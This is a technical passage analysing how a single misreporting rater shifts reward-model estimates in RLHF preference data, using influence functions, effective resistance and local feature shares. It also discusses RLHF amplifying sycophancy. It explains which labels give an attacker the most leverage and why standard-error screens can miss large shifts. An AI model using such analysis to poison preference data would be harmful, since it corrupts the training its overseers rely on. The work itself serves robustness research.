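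For other values of p, a rater needs about √(Np/(1−p)) labels to shift the gap by one standard error. In a pool of 10,000, that is about 23 labels when the others pick A 5% of the time and about 436 when they pick it 95% of the time. Individual pairs rarely receive close to 10,000 labels. When a pair has only a handful, chance disagreement among honest raters can easily have a larger effect than one occasional misreporter.

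Standard errors are a poor measure of shifts on very lopsided pairs, because they depend on the labels that the rater may have changed. *Location-adjusted Wald statistics* works through a case with 32 outcomes, testing whether the log-odds are zero by dividing the estimate by its standard error. The ratio falls from 3.64 with 28 successes to 3.38 with 31. If a success is a win for A over B, a misreport that turns three of B's four wins into wins for A raises the gap by 1.49, from 1.95 to 3.43. But the standard error nearly doubles, so by this test the evidence that raters prefer A becomes slightly weaker. Anyone who screens for suspicious shifts with such a ratio could miss one of the largest.

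### The same formula in work on rater stress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, arrive at the same log-odds formula by modeling their hypothesis that raters working under prolonged distress come to favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. In their model, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, which raises their probability of choosing a given response from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The pooled rate is then p₀ + fδ, and the reward gap shifts by logit(p₀ + fδ) − logit(p₀). In the notation above, f is α, p and t both equal p₀, and q is p₀ + δ. The arithmetic is the same whether one rater or many supply the affected labels.

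Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's worked example moves a pair's preference rate from 0.50 to 0.53, which shifts the reward gap by 0.12. This would happen, for example, if the rate changed by 15 percentage points in 20% of the labels. They describe their parameter values as illustrative and in need of empirical validation, so the example shows the size of a hypothetical effect and does not estimate what stress does to real preference data. The result also depends heavily on the starting rate. The same three-point increase from 0.90 to 0.93 would shift the gap by 0.39.

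Raters who share a vendor or working conditions may also make correlated judgments. For clusters of 200 raters with a correlation of 0.1, and one label per rater, 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. The systematic shift stays at 0.12, but the standard error on an evenly split pair rises from 0.06 to 0.29. The shift therefore falls from almost two standard errors to less than half of one, which makes it harder to detect. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters directly, so the 0.1 is another assumption.

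Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also follow the shift into training. Under the idealized result described earlier, where training multiplies a response's probability by e^(βr), a shift in the gap multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(β × shift). For a rater who always reports A and has t = p, this factor is (1 + ω/p)^β. With a 1% share and β = 10, it is 1.2 for an evenly split pair (p = 0.5) and 6.3 for a lopsided one (p = 0.05). But if A and B were equally likely before training, the smaller factor raises the trained model's chance of giving A from 50% to 55%, while the larger one raises it from about one in six trillion to one in a trillion. Under strong training, a small misreport therefore changes behavior at near-ties rather than on lopsided pairs, even though it moves the reward gap only a ninth as far at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.05.

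Weak training reverses this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when β is small, whether training makes a language model more or less likely to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs depends on the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses. They warn that a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones in that average. For example, suppose there are ten prompts, each with one agreeing and one correcting response that are equally likely before training. On nine of them raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time, and on the tenth they pick it 1% of the time. The average gap is −0.09, so weak training makes the model slightly less sycophantic. If one rater with 2% of the comparisons on each prompt instead picks the agreeing response every time, when their honest labels would have matched everyone else's, the average becomes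 +0.05 and weak training makes the model more sycophantic. Nearly four fifths of the change comes from the tenth prompt, where the agreeing response still loses 97% of the time.

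## The influence function of a rater's labels

With three or more responses, or with shared features, the balance equation seldom has a closed-form solution, so finding the exact shift means fitting the model twice. It takes less computation to work out how fast the estimate starts to move as the rater's labels change, and assume it keeps moving at that rate. Statisticians call this first-order prediction an influence function.

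Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in 1974 in robust statistics, the study of how estimates behave when some of the data are bad. Louis Jaeckel had described the same approximation two years earlier as the "infinitesimal jackknife". *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces precursors to the 1940s. Daryl Pregibon developed similar diagnostics for logistic regression in 1981, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang popularized the method in machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Most of this work predicts what happens when an analyst removes or reweights data. Koh and Liang also consider replacing a training example with an altered copy, and a misreport is a replacement that changes only the label.

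### Differentiating the balance equation

Let y_i be the rater's truthful label on comparison i and y_i′ the reported one. Imagine the labels moving gradually from the first to the second, so that at stage s, between 0 and 1, the label is y_i + s(y_i′ − y_i). No rater gives fractional labels, but they cause no trouble in the likelihood. The balance equation at stage s is

Σ_i σ(θ·x_i) x_i = Σ_i y_i x_i + s Σ_i (y_i′ − y_i) x_i.

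Now differentiate both sides with respect to s. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the left-hand side becomes H times the rate at which θ moves, where

H = Σ_i σ(θ·x_i) (1 − σ(θ·x_i)) x_i x_iᵀ.

Here x_i x_iᵀ is the square table of products of the entries of x_i. H is the curvature matrix, the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood. The right-hand side becomes the rater's net change in the observed totals. Solving for the rate of movement at the truthful estimate and extrapolating to s = 1 gives

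shift ≈ H⁻¹ Σ (y_i′ − y_i) x_i.

The sum runs over the misreporting rater's comparisons, while H includes everyone's. If every response has its own reward, H is invertible only after the analyst fixes one reward at zero. Multiplying the result by a pair's feature difference gives the shift in that pair's reward gap.

The factor y_i′ − y_i is 1 where the rater turned a loss for the first response into a win, −1 where the rater did the reverse, and 0 where the label is truthful. It does not depend on the fitted probability. *DIVINE* (2021), a paper on selecting influential training examples, derives the same simplification for a flipped label in logistic regression. The effect of removing a label does depend on the fitted probability. If the model gives A a 95% chance against B, removing one of A's wins changes the balance by only 0.05, while removing one of B's wins changes it by 0.95. Turning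 a win for A into a win for B always changes it by 1.

H measures how strongly the comparisons constrain the estimate in each direction. A comparison contributes σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the model gives even odds and 0.0475 when it gives 95%. A comparison on a near-unanimous pair therefore constrains the estimate less than a fifth as strongly as one on an even pair. The inverse of H also gives the estimated standard errors, so a given change in the totals moves the estimate furthest in the directions where honest data measure it least precisely.

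For two responses every x_i equals 1. If m is the truthful pooled rate, H is Nm(1 − m), and the rater changes αN(q − t) labels on balance. The prediction is then

shift ≈ α(q − t) / (m(1 − m)).

With t = p and q = 1, so that m = p, this reduces to α/p, the linear approximation found earlier.

The influence formula for logistic regression in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) needs correcting. The paper uses influence functions to find the comparisons on which chatbot leaderboards depend most, but its formula multiplies each comparison's influence by an extra p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the comparison's fitted probability. This factor does not appear in the derivation above or in the deletion formula in SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a software manual that follows Pregibon. For two responses, the extra factor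 would change α/p to α(1 − p). With a 1% share and p = 0.05, the predicted shift would be about 0.01, while the exact shift is 0.18.

The factor may come from the "working residual" that some fitting algorithms use, (y − p̂)/(p̂(1 − p̂)). The denominator of this residual would cancel the factor. Huang and colleagues refit the model before they report any change in ranking, so their reported changes do not depend on the printed formula.

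### Relabeling as a Newton step

Newton's method finds the maximum of a function in steps. Each step approximates the function near the current point by a parabola with the same slope and curvature, then jumps to the top of the parabola. For a log-likelihood, the jump is H⁻¹ times the slope.

The influence estimate is exactly one Newton step from the truthful estimate toward the fit for the misreported labels. At the truthful estimate, the slope of the new log-likelihood is Σ(y_i′ − σ(θ·x_i)) x_i, which reduces to Σ(y_i′ − y_i) x_i because the truthful labels satisfy the balance equation there. The curvature is still H, because H contains no labels. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, writes out the first and second derivatives for a Bradley–Terry model with a free reward per response, and only the first contains the labels. The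 Newton step is therefore H⁻¹ Σ(y_i′ − y_i) x_i.

This equality fails when an analyst adds or removes comparisons, because that immediately changes the curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that a Newton step, unlike an influence function, accounts for this change. The earlier pool of ten raters with 100 labels each shows the difference.

| Change to the pool | Influence | One Newton step | Refit |
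|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth rater switches from truthful labels to always A | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Remove the tenth rater, who always reports A | −0.217 | −0.242 | −0.245 |
| Add 100 labels for A to the truthful pool | 0.233 | 0.211 | 0.209 |

Influence understates the removal's effect by about a tenth and overstates the addition's by about as much. Koh and colleagues find the same tendencies more generally. Across 1,700 groups of training examples per dataset, influence usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, although it ranked the groups well. Their paper also gives a correction for removing copies of a single example, which with two responses means dividing the influence estimate by one minus the removed share. Dividing −0.217 by 0.9 gives the Newton figure of −0.242.

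A Newton step is still approximate, because H changes as the estimate moves. In the variant where the misreport raises A's wins from 950 to 980 out of 1,000, the first step gives a shift of 0.63. Recomputing H and stepping again brings the shift to 0.90, and a third step brings it to 0.95, which matches the exact answer to two decimals. An analyst who has only the reported labels would have to start from the misreported fit, where H is smaller, so the same formula would overestimate the shift as 1.53.

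Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, tested a relabeling formula of this kind by retraining. For each test item, they looked for the fewest training labels whose reversal would change a logistic regression's classification. They added labels in order of predicted influence until the predicted probability crossed the threshold, and often needed less than 2% of the training set. When they reversed those labels and retrained, the classification changed in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset and features. The test is demanding because the search stops as soon as the predicted probability crosses the threshold, so even a slight overestimate of the labels' influence counts as a failure.

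If developers train the whole language model, the features are no longer fixed, and the curvature gains a term that contains the labels. Relabeling then changes the curvature, so the equality with a Newton step no longer holds. The curvature matrix is also too large to invert. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which one comparison's gradient had 42 million entries. They approximated the inverse using only gradients and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They wanted to flag suspect labels, which requires less precision than predicting how far a reward will move. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead estimates a reward model's sensitivity to the weight of each training pair by sampling models close to the trained one.

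### An example with three responses

Suppose raters compare A, B and C, with 100 comparisons for each pair, and every pair splits evenly, so all three rewards are equal. One rater then changes ten labels from B-over-A to A-over-B, so A now beats B 60 times out of 100.

Fix C's reward at zero, which leaves the rewards of A and B as unknowns. Each response takes part in 200 comparisons, each contributing 0.25, so the diagonal entries of H are 50. The 100 comparisons between A and B make the off-diagonal entries −25. The misreport adds ten wins to A's total and takes ten from B's. If a and b are the shifts in the two rewards, the influence formula becomes

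50a − 25b = 10 and −25a + 50b = −10.

The solution is a = 0.133 and b = −0.133, so the predicted shift in the A–B gap is 0.267.

A refit gives almost the same answer. By symmetry, A's reward is g/2, B's is −g/2 and C's stays at zero. A now has 110 wins in total, so the balance equation is 100σ(g) + 100σ(g/2) = 110, which gives g = 0.268.

The A–B comparisons alone would imply a gap of log(60/40), or 0.41. The fitted gap is much smaller because of the comparisons with C. Raters still rate A equal to C and C equal to B, but the Bradley–Terry gap between A and B must equal the A–C gap plus the C–B gap. The model therefore cannot give A 60 expected wins over B and 50 over C. Instead it gives A 56.7 and 53.3, which add up to the required 110.

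### Comparisons as an electrical network

When each response has its own reward, H also describes a network of electrical resistors. Each response is a junction, and each compared pair is a wire between two junctions. The wire's conductance, the ease with which it carries current, is the number of comparisons times σ(1 − σ). Turning ten B-over-A labels into A-over-B corresponds to feeding ten units of current in at A and drawing them out at B. The resulting voltages are the predicted shifts in the rewards, and the current along a wire is the predicted change in the number of wins on that pair.

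The effective resistance between two junctions is the voltage difference between them per unit of current, with the whole network connected. If a rater changes labels only on the A–B pair, the influence formula therefore becomes

shift in the A–B gap ≈ (net labels changed) × (effective resistance between A and B).

Chen states that resistances in series add and conductances in parallel add. The direct wire between A and B has a conductance of 100 × 0.25 = 25. The route through C consists of two such wires in series, so its resistance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and its conductance is 12.5. Together the two routes have a conductance of 37.5, so the effective resistance is 0.0267. Multiplying this by the ten changed labels gives 0.267. Two thirds of the current flows directly and one third through C, which is why the refit raised A's expected wins over B by 6.7 and over C by 3.3.

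An indirect comparison protects a gap less than a direct one does. The 200 comparisons involving C add as much conductance between A and B as 50 more direct comparisons would. If raters had compared only A and B, 150 times with an even split, ten changed labels would make the count 85 to 65. The estimated gap would then be log(85/65), which is also 0.268.

Rayleigh's monotonicity law implies that adding comparisons anywhere in the network cannot raise any effective resistance, provided the fitted gaps stay the same. But spreading a fixed number of comparisons over more responses can raise it. If N comparisons cover every pair of n responses equally and each pair's labels split evenly, the effective resistance between any two responses is 4(n − 1)/N. With 300 comparisons, one changed label moves the gap on its own pair by 0.013 when there are two responses, 0.027 when there are three and 0.12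 when there are ten.

A label's influence also depends on how the comparisons are distributed across responses. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) shows that in a well-connected network where no pair is compared more than once, the effective resistance between two responses depends mainly on how many comparisons each has. If both responses in every pair are equally likely to win, it is about 4/d_A + 4/d_B, where d_A and d_B are the numbers of comparisons involving A and B. Suppose A is a recent addition with 20 comparisons and B has 200. Changing one label between them shifts the gap in their rewards by about 0.22, of which about 0.20 is a change in A's reward.

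Statisticians first applied effective resistance to these models to study sampling error. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved that with many comparisons per pair, the error in the estimated qualities scales with the square root of the network's resistance. Han and colleagues proved a similar bound for individual gaps, with an added term that depends on how well connected the whole network is. When that term is negligible, the square root of the effective resistance is the standard error of the gap. In the example, the comparisons with C lower the standard error by 18%, from 0.20 to 0.16, and the predicted effect of the ten labels by a third. That effect therefore falls from 2.0 to 1.6 standard errors.

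The network also limits how far a misreport on one pair can move other gaps. The voltage difference between any two junctions is at most the difference between the points where current enters and leaves, which Han and colleagues call the maximum principle. A rater who changes labels only between A and B therefore moves the A–B gap at least as far as any other. In the example, the A–C and C–B gaps move by 0.13 each. The same limit holds for a full refit because the exact shift satisfies the same equations with slightly different positive conductances.

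### Pairs that nobody compared

A misreport can change the reward gap between two responses that no rater compared. Suppose raters compare A with C and C with B, but never A with B. The predicted A–B gap is the sum of the A–C and C–B gaps. The comparisons form a chain without loops, so the model fits each compared pair exactly, and any shift in the A–C gap carries over in full to the A–B gap. If each compared pair has 100 evenly split comparisons and a rater changes ten C-over-A labels to A-over-C, the A–C and A–B gaps both shift by 0.41.

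Equal shifts in two reward gaps can change the predicted probabilities by very different amounts. Suppose A beats C in 990 of 1,000 comparisons and C beats B in 20 of 1,000. The odds of A over B are then 99 × (20/980), or about 2 to 1, so the model predicts that A would win 67% of the time. Suppose also that one rater supplied ten of the A–C comparisons, truthfully picking A each time, and never compared A with B. If that rater had reported C all ten times instead, A's win rate against C would fall from 99% to 98%, but its predicted win rate against B would fall from 67% to 50%.

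Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyze this sensitivity. Write p_AC for the model's probability that A beats C, and so on. Holding p_CB fixed, their derivative of p_AB with respect to p_AC can be written as

p_AB(1 − p_AB) / (p_AC(1 − p_AC)).

In the example above, this ratio is 0.221/0.0099, or about 22, so a small change in A's rate against C changes its predicted rate against B about 22 times as much. The paper's own illustration also starts from rates of 0.99 and 0.02. It compares two models that learn 0.9999 and 0.9801 for the first rate, and gives their predictions for the uncompared pair as about 0.96 and 0.50. By the paper's formula, the 0.96 should be 0.995, which makes the contrast slightly larger.

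The effect is this strong only when raters are nearly unanimous on both compared pairs and the two large gaps almost cancel. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, the sensitivity to p_AC would exceed 2 about 7% of the time and 10 about 0.3% of the time if p_AC and p_CB were equally likely to take any values between 0 and 1. Real rates may be less evenly spread. For instance, a dataset in which almost everyone rejects harmful responses would contain many near-unanimous pairs.

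Even a few direct comparisons greatly reduce the effect of false labels. If raters in the example had also compared A with B 100 times and chosen A 67 times, the same ten false labels would lower A's predicted rate against B only to 62%. Those 100 comparisons have a conductance of about 22, while the 2,000 comparisons on the route through C have a conductance of under 7.

To test whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli generated synthetic preference data about dogs, cats and birds. They set the preference for the first animal over the second at 99%, varied the preference for the second over the third from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and left out comparisons between the first and third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model's output probabilities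 and needs no separate reward model. They then estimated the trained model's preferences by asking about each pair 200 times. Small changes in the training data sometimes moved a learned preference from near 0% to near 100%. Some of these large changes occurred where the formula does not imply high sensitivity, which they tentatively attribute to biases in the language model and difficulties in training.

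## Linear features and the rater's local share

When a reward model scores responses by shared features, a rater can change the rewards of responses they never saw. How far a feature's weight moves depends mainly on the rater's share of the comparisons that test that feature, which can be much larger or smaller than their share of the whole dataset. The balance equation gives exact results when either the responses in every pair differ in only one feature or the feature differences follow a Gaussian distribution.

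### Pairs that differ in one feature

Suppose every feature is either present or absent, and the two responses in each pair differ in exactly one. If the response that has the feature comes first, x has a 1 in that feature's place and zeros elsewhere. The balance equation for feature j then involves only the comparisons that test feature j, and only the weight θ_j:

(comparisons that test j) × σ(θ_j) = (comparisons that the response with j wins).

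Estimating the weight of feature j is the two-response problem with "has the feature" and "lacks the feature" in place of A and B. The weight is the log-odds that raters choose the response with the feature. All the earlier formulas apply if the local share α_j, the rater's fraction of the comparisons that test feature j, replaces α. The rates p, t and q now describe how often raters pick the response with the feature.

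Suppose a rater supplied 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, and the feature is whether a response advises seeing a doctor. The two responses differ on this feature in only 500 comparisons, and 250 of those came from this rater, who labels many medical prompts. The other 250 split evenly, as the rater's honest labels would. If the rater instead always picks the response with the advice, that response wins 375 times out of 500, and the feature's weight rises from 0 to log 3, or 1.10. Using the rater's overall share of 1% in the formula would give a weight of 0.02. The inflated weight would also look precise, with a standard error of about 0.10, because the usual standard error depends on the number of comparisons, not the number of raters.

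The local share can be written as

α_j = α × (fraction of the rater's comparisons that test j) / (fraction of all comparisons that test j).

In the example, the rater's local share is 0.01 × 0.25/0.005, or 0.5. A rater who labels a random sample of the pairs has a local share close to α on every feature. A rater who labels only pairs that test one feature has a local share of α divided by that feature's frequency, so a rater can gain the most influence over rare features.

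These effects add up across features. If the same rater had a local share of one half on three such features and always favored them, the reward gap between a response with all three and a response with none would shift by 3.30. The predicted win rate would rise from 50% to 96%, although no rater compared such a pair.

### Pairs that differ in several features

Real pairs usually differ in more than one respect. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven preference datasets with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that describe data as short lists of active features. They described each pair with about four of 32 features, because longer lists added redundant features and barely improved predictions of the raters' choices.

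Some features are rare. In PRISM, a dataset whose raters hold conversations about values with many language models, a feature with a prevalence of 4% distinguishes responses that give substantive information about abortion. PRISM's raters start the conversations themselves, so a rater who supplied 1% of the comparisons and wrote only about abortion could have a local share of up to 25%. If that rater always picked the more informative answer and the other raters were evenly split, the one-feature formula gives a shift of 0.51 in the feature's weight.

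That formula is only approximate when pairs differ in several features. It works to first order if the features vary independently across pairs and the reward gaps are modest, because the curvature matrix H is then nearly diagonal and the influence formula gives each weight separately. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides some evidence that real data can come close to this. The paper used GPT-4 to assess 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons on 24 features, fitted a logistic regression, and reported the predicted win rate for a pair that differs in only one feature. Most correlations between the estimated effects of different features were below 0.3, as one would expect if H were nearly diagonal.

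When two features usually occur together, the relevant local share is the rater's share of the comparisons that separate them. Suppose that in 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons, one response is longer and is the only one that cites a source. In the other 100, the responses are the same length and only one cites a source. If a is the weight on being longer and b is the weight on citing a source, the first group determines a + b and the second determines b.

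Now suppose one rater supplied 50 of those 100 comparisons and no others. Honest labels would split evenly in both halves, but this rater always picks the response with a source. This raises b by 1.10, and because a + b stays the same, a falls by 1.10. The rater has greatly reduced the reward for length, despite supplying 0.5% of the dataset and never labeling a pair that differed in length.

### Features that only one rater tests

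A rater's local share for a feature is 100% when no other rater's pairs differ in it. The balance equation for that feature then contains only this rater's comparisons, and α no longer matters. If the rater labels 20 pairs that differ only in the feature and picks the response that has it 15 times, the weight is log 3, regardless of the pool's size. If the honest labels would have split 10 to 10, the shift is 1.10, the full change in the log-odds of the rater's own labels. If the rater picks the response with the feature all 20 times, the data are separated and the weight has no finite estimate.

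If the rater's 20 pairs also differ in other features, the other raters affect the untested feature's weight indirectly, through the weights on those other features. More comparisons from them make those weights more precise but add no direct information about the feature they haven't tested. These raters may still care a great deal about that feature, unlike in the example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, where one rater exaggerates a preference about something nobody values.

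The usual way of generating responses leaves some features almost untested. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but a dataset can capture this preference only if the language model produces both kinds of reply.

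To measure how often that happens, they sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned toward traditional values, such as religious belief, and 30% included one that leaned toward "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security over individual autonomy. When they had a model write all four responses together and asked for diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. GPT-4o classified the responses. It had agreed with hand-made labels 80% to 91% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is large.

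This way of generating responses also limits the influence of a rater who keeps steering conversations toward religion. Other raters' pairs would test the same feature more often, which would lower that rater's local share.

Movva and colleagues found a related contrast between PRISM and the dataset Zhang and colleagues collected with their method. Raters for both received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Pairs in Zhang and colleagues' dataset differ more in topic and the values they express.

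### Gaussian feature differences

At the other extreme, every pair differs in every feature. Let the entries of the feature difference x be independent standard normal variables. The other raters pick the first response with probability σ(θ·x), where θ is now their shared reward vector, and the misreporting rater uses a different vector η in place of θ. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a similar model from voting theory, linear social choice, which represents each voter as a direction in a fixed feature space. Assume that everyone labels the same mix of pairs, so the rater's local share is α on every feature, and that the dataset is large enough to ignore sampling error.

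Write v for the pooled reward vector and E for the average over pairs. The balance equation is then

E[σ(v·x) x] = (1−α) E[σ(θ·x) x] + α E[σ(η·x) x].

All three averages have the same form, which Stein's lemma simplifies. *Computationally Efficient Robust Estimation of Sparse Functionals* (2017) states the lemma for a standard normal vector x and any sufficiently regular function G as

E[G(x) x] = E[∇G(x)],

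where ∇G is the gradient of G. If G(x) = σ(v·x), the gradient is σ′(v·x) v, which is always a positive multiple of v. The average E[σ(v·x) x] therefore points in the same direction as v. To find its length, let Z = v·x/|v| be the component of x in that direction. Z is itself a standard normal variable, so the length is m(|v|), where

m(s) = E[Z σ(sZ)].

Treating the other two averages in the same way gives

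m(|v|) v/|v| = (1−α) m(|θ|) θ/|θ| + α m(|η|) η/|η|.

The pooled reward points along a weighted average of the raters' directions. Each direction's weight is its share of the comparisons times a factor m(s), which depends on how strong the reported preferences are. Here s = |θ|, the length of a rater's reported reward vector, is the standard deviation of the reward gap across pairs, so raters with longer vectors choose more consistently. The factor m(s) is about s/4 for small s and 0.207 at s = 1, and it approaches 1/√(2π), or 0.399, as choices become fully consistent.

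David Brillinger used Stein's lemma in 1982 to prove a closely related result. As *Merging Two Cultures* (2021) restates it, ordinary linear regression on Gaussian predictors gives weights proportional to the true ones, even if the outcome is a nonlinear function of the predictors' weighted sum. Brillinger assumed the outcome depends on a single weighted sum, which is false when pooled raters follow different vectors.

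Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker (2016) show in *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* that the assumption is unnecessary, because the labels appear on only one side of the balance equation and the lemma applies to the other. Logistic and linear regression therefore give proportional weights however the labels arise. They note that Ronald Fisher had observed this proportionality for logistic regression in the 1930s, and use it to speed up fitting. With pooled raters, v therefore has the same direction as the linear-regression weights, and each rater contributes to those weights exactly in proportion to their share.

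### How far one rater turns the reward

Let |θ| = 1, so that the other raters pick the higher-reward response about two thirds of the time. Suppose the misreporting rater's true preferences also follow θ, but they report according to a feature that has no weight in θ, so η is perpendicular to θ. Honest labels would have given v = θ. The misreport rotates the reward by an angle whose tangent is ω m(|η|)/m(|θ|), where ω is the share ratio. The last column of the table gives the share at which the pooled reward becomes zero if the rater instead reports the exact opposite of θ.

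| Strength of the reports, \|η\| | m(\|η\|) | Turn at a 1% share | Turn at a 5% share | Share that cancels θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.3° | 1.7° | 64% |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.6° | 3.0° | 50% |
| 2 | 0.303 | 0.8° | 4.4° | 41% |
| 4 | 0.365 | 1.0° | 5.3° | 36% |
| Always follows η | 0.399 | 1.1° | 5.8° | 34% |

Stronger reports have diminishing returns. Doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 increases the turn by about 75%, while raising it from 4 to complete consistency adds less than 10%. A rater who always follows η has 1.93 times the weight of one who reports with strength 1. If the rater cared about the perpendicular feature with strength 1, honest labels at a 5% share would turn the reward by 3.0°, so the misreport would account for only 2.8° of the 5.8°.

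Because the feature differences are spread equally in all directions, rotating the reward vector by δ degrees reverses the order of the two responses in a fraction δ/180 of pairs. A rotation of 1.1° reverses about 0.6% of pairs, and 5.8° reverses about 3.2%. In most of these pairs, the honest raters give the two responses nearly equal rewards.

A rater who always opposes θ shrinks the reward vector but does not change its direction until the rater's share is large enough to cancel it. If |θ| is 10, the other raters pick the higher-reward response about 95% of the time. An opposing rater with a 5% share cuts the length of the pooled vector from 10 to about 3.3, but every pair keeps its order. This rater would need a share of almost 50% to cancel the reward, compared with 34% when |θ| is 1.

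The formula also holds for correlated Gaussian features if we replace the length of each vector with the standard deviation of the corresponding reward gap. For other distributions it is approximate. Erdogdu and colleagues prove that the logistic weights, suitably rescaled, differ from the linear-regression weights by at most a constant divided by the number of features. Their proof requires, among other conditions, that a linear transformation makes the features independent and that the reward depends on many of them. If only a few weights are nonzero, the bound is a constant divided by the number of nonzero weights. The Gaussian formula should therefore be more accurate for the thousands of numbers inside a language model than for a list of 32 features of which only about four differ in any pair.

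### Dependence on the sampled pairs

The rater's effect also depends on how similar the paired responses are. If developers sample more similar responses, so that every feature difference halves, the honest raters' reward gaps halve too. This has the same effect as reducing |θ| from 1 to 0.5, and makes the honest raters' choices less consistent. A rater who always chooses the response with more of a feature perpendicular to θ, however small the difference, is as consistent as before. With 5% of the comparisons, this rater now turns the reward by 10.1° instead of 5.8°. A rater who always opposes θ can now cancel the reward with 23% of the comparisons instead of 34%.

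Raters may also label different mixes of pairs. If all reward gaps are small and the features are uncorrelated, the balance equation becomes linear, and the pooled weight on feature j is

v_j = (1−α_j) θ_j + α_j η_j.

Here α_j is the rater's fraction of the total squared difference in feature j, which extends the local share to features that can differ by any amount. Suppose a rater supplied 1% of the comparisons, and the two responses in their pairs typically differ in length by ten times as much as in other raters' pairs. Each of this rater's comparisons then counts about 100 times as much toward α_j as another rater's, so the rater's local share on length is about 50%.

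In the earlier cycle of preferences, the choice of pairs changed the pooled reward even though every rater was honest. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this can happen whenever no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the pooled preferences exactly. Their proof uses the balance equation for win rates. Sampling the responses from a different source changes these rates, and for at least one source the old reward no longer matches them.

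To illustrate disagreement, they imagine three groups of raters, each with a firm opinion about one pair and no preference on the other two. One group prefers B to A, another A to C, and the third C to B. If the groups are equally large, each preference wins two thirds of the time in the pooled data. This is again a cycle, so the fitted rewards are equal if the three responses are sampled equally often. But if A makes up half of the sampled responses, and B and C a quarter each, B is compared more often with A, which it usually beats, than with C, which it usually loses to. The fit then puts B 0.17 above A and A 0.17 above C.

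In the same example, with the responses sampled equally often, A gets the highest reward if the group that prefers B to A is slightly smaller than the others, and B gets it if that group is slightly larger. A small misreport could therefore change which response the trained model gives.

Uneven attention can have a similar effect without any disagreement. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters who share one reward but notice some differences more easily than others, so a large but subtle difference can look like a near-tie. In Xing's three-response example, the majority is right on every pair, yet the fitted rewards rank the best response second. Suppose raters pick A over B and A over C 52.5% of the time, and B over C 62% of the time. If they compare all pairs equally often, B gets the highest fitted reward. A gets it if they compare A with B more than about twice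 as often as each of the other pairs.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result that explains these reversals. With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry fitting minimizes the average mismatch (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the actual and predicted preference rates, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it. If some reward fits every pair exactly, the mismatch can be zero, so the weights make no difference. Otherwise, comparing one pair more often draws the fit toward the preferences on that pair, possibly worsening the fit on others.

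Developers can partly correct for uneven sampling by reweighting comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites a 2025 result that a suitably weighted Bradley–Terry fit can satisfy a robustness condition for clones, which are near-copies of a response. The local share is then a share of the total weight, as with weighted rankings. If one rater supplied half the comparisons on a rare feature, giving all comparisons on that feature more weight still leaves the rater with half the influence over the feature's weight. It also makes the fit follow those comparisons more closely where they conflict with others.

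## When the shift is proportional to the share and when it is not

With two responses, the actual shift can be much smaller than the proportional shift the influence function predicts, or larger than it. Larger models rarely have an exact formula to check the prediction against, but the sigmoid's slope changes at a bounded rate, which limits the prediction's error.

### A limit on the error of the linear prediction

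With fixed features, a refit differs from the influence prediction only because the curvature matrix H changes as the estimate moves. Each comparison enters H through the slope of the sigmoid, σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The logarithm of this slope changes at the rate 1 − 2σ(z), which lies between −1 and 1, so when a comparison's fitted log-odds move by c, its slope rises or falls by at most a factor of e^c. For c = 0.2, that factor is 1.22. If the log-odds rise by 0.2, the slope increases by 20% for a pair with a fitted probability of 5%, but falls by only 1% for an evenly split pair.

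Let Δ be the exact shift in the weights. Subtracting the truthful balance equation from the misreported one gives

Σ_i [σ((θ + Δ)·x_i) − σ(θ·x_i)] x_i = Σ_i (y_i′ − y_i) x_i.

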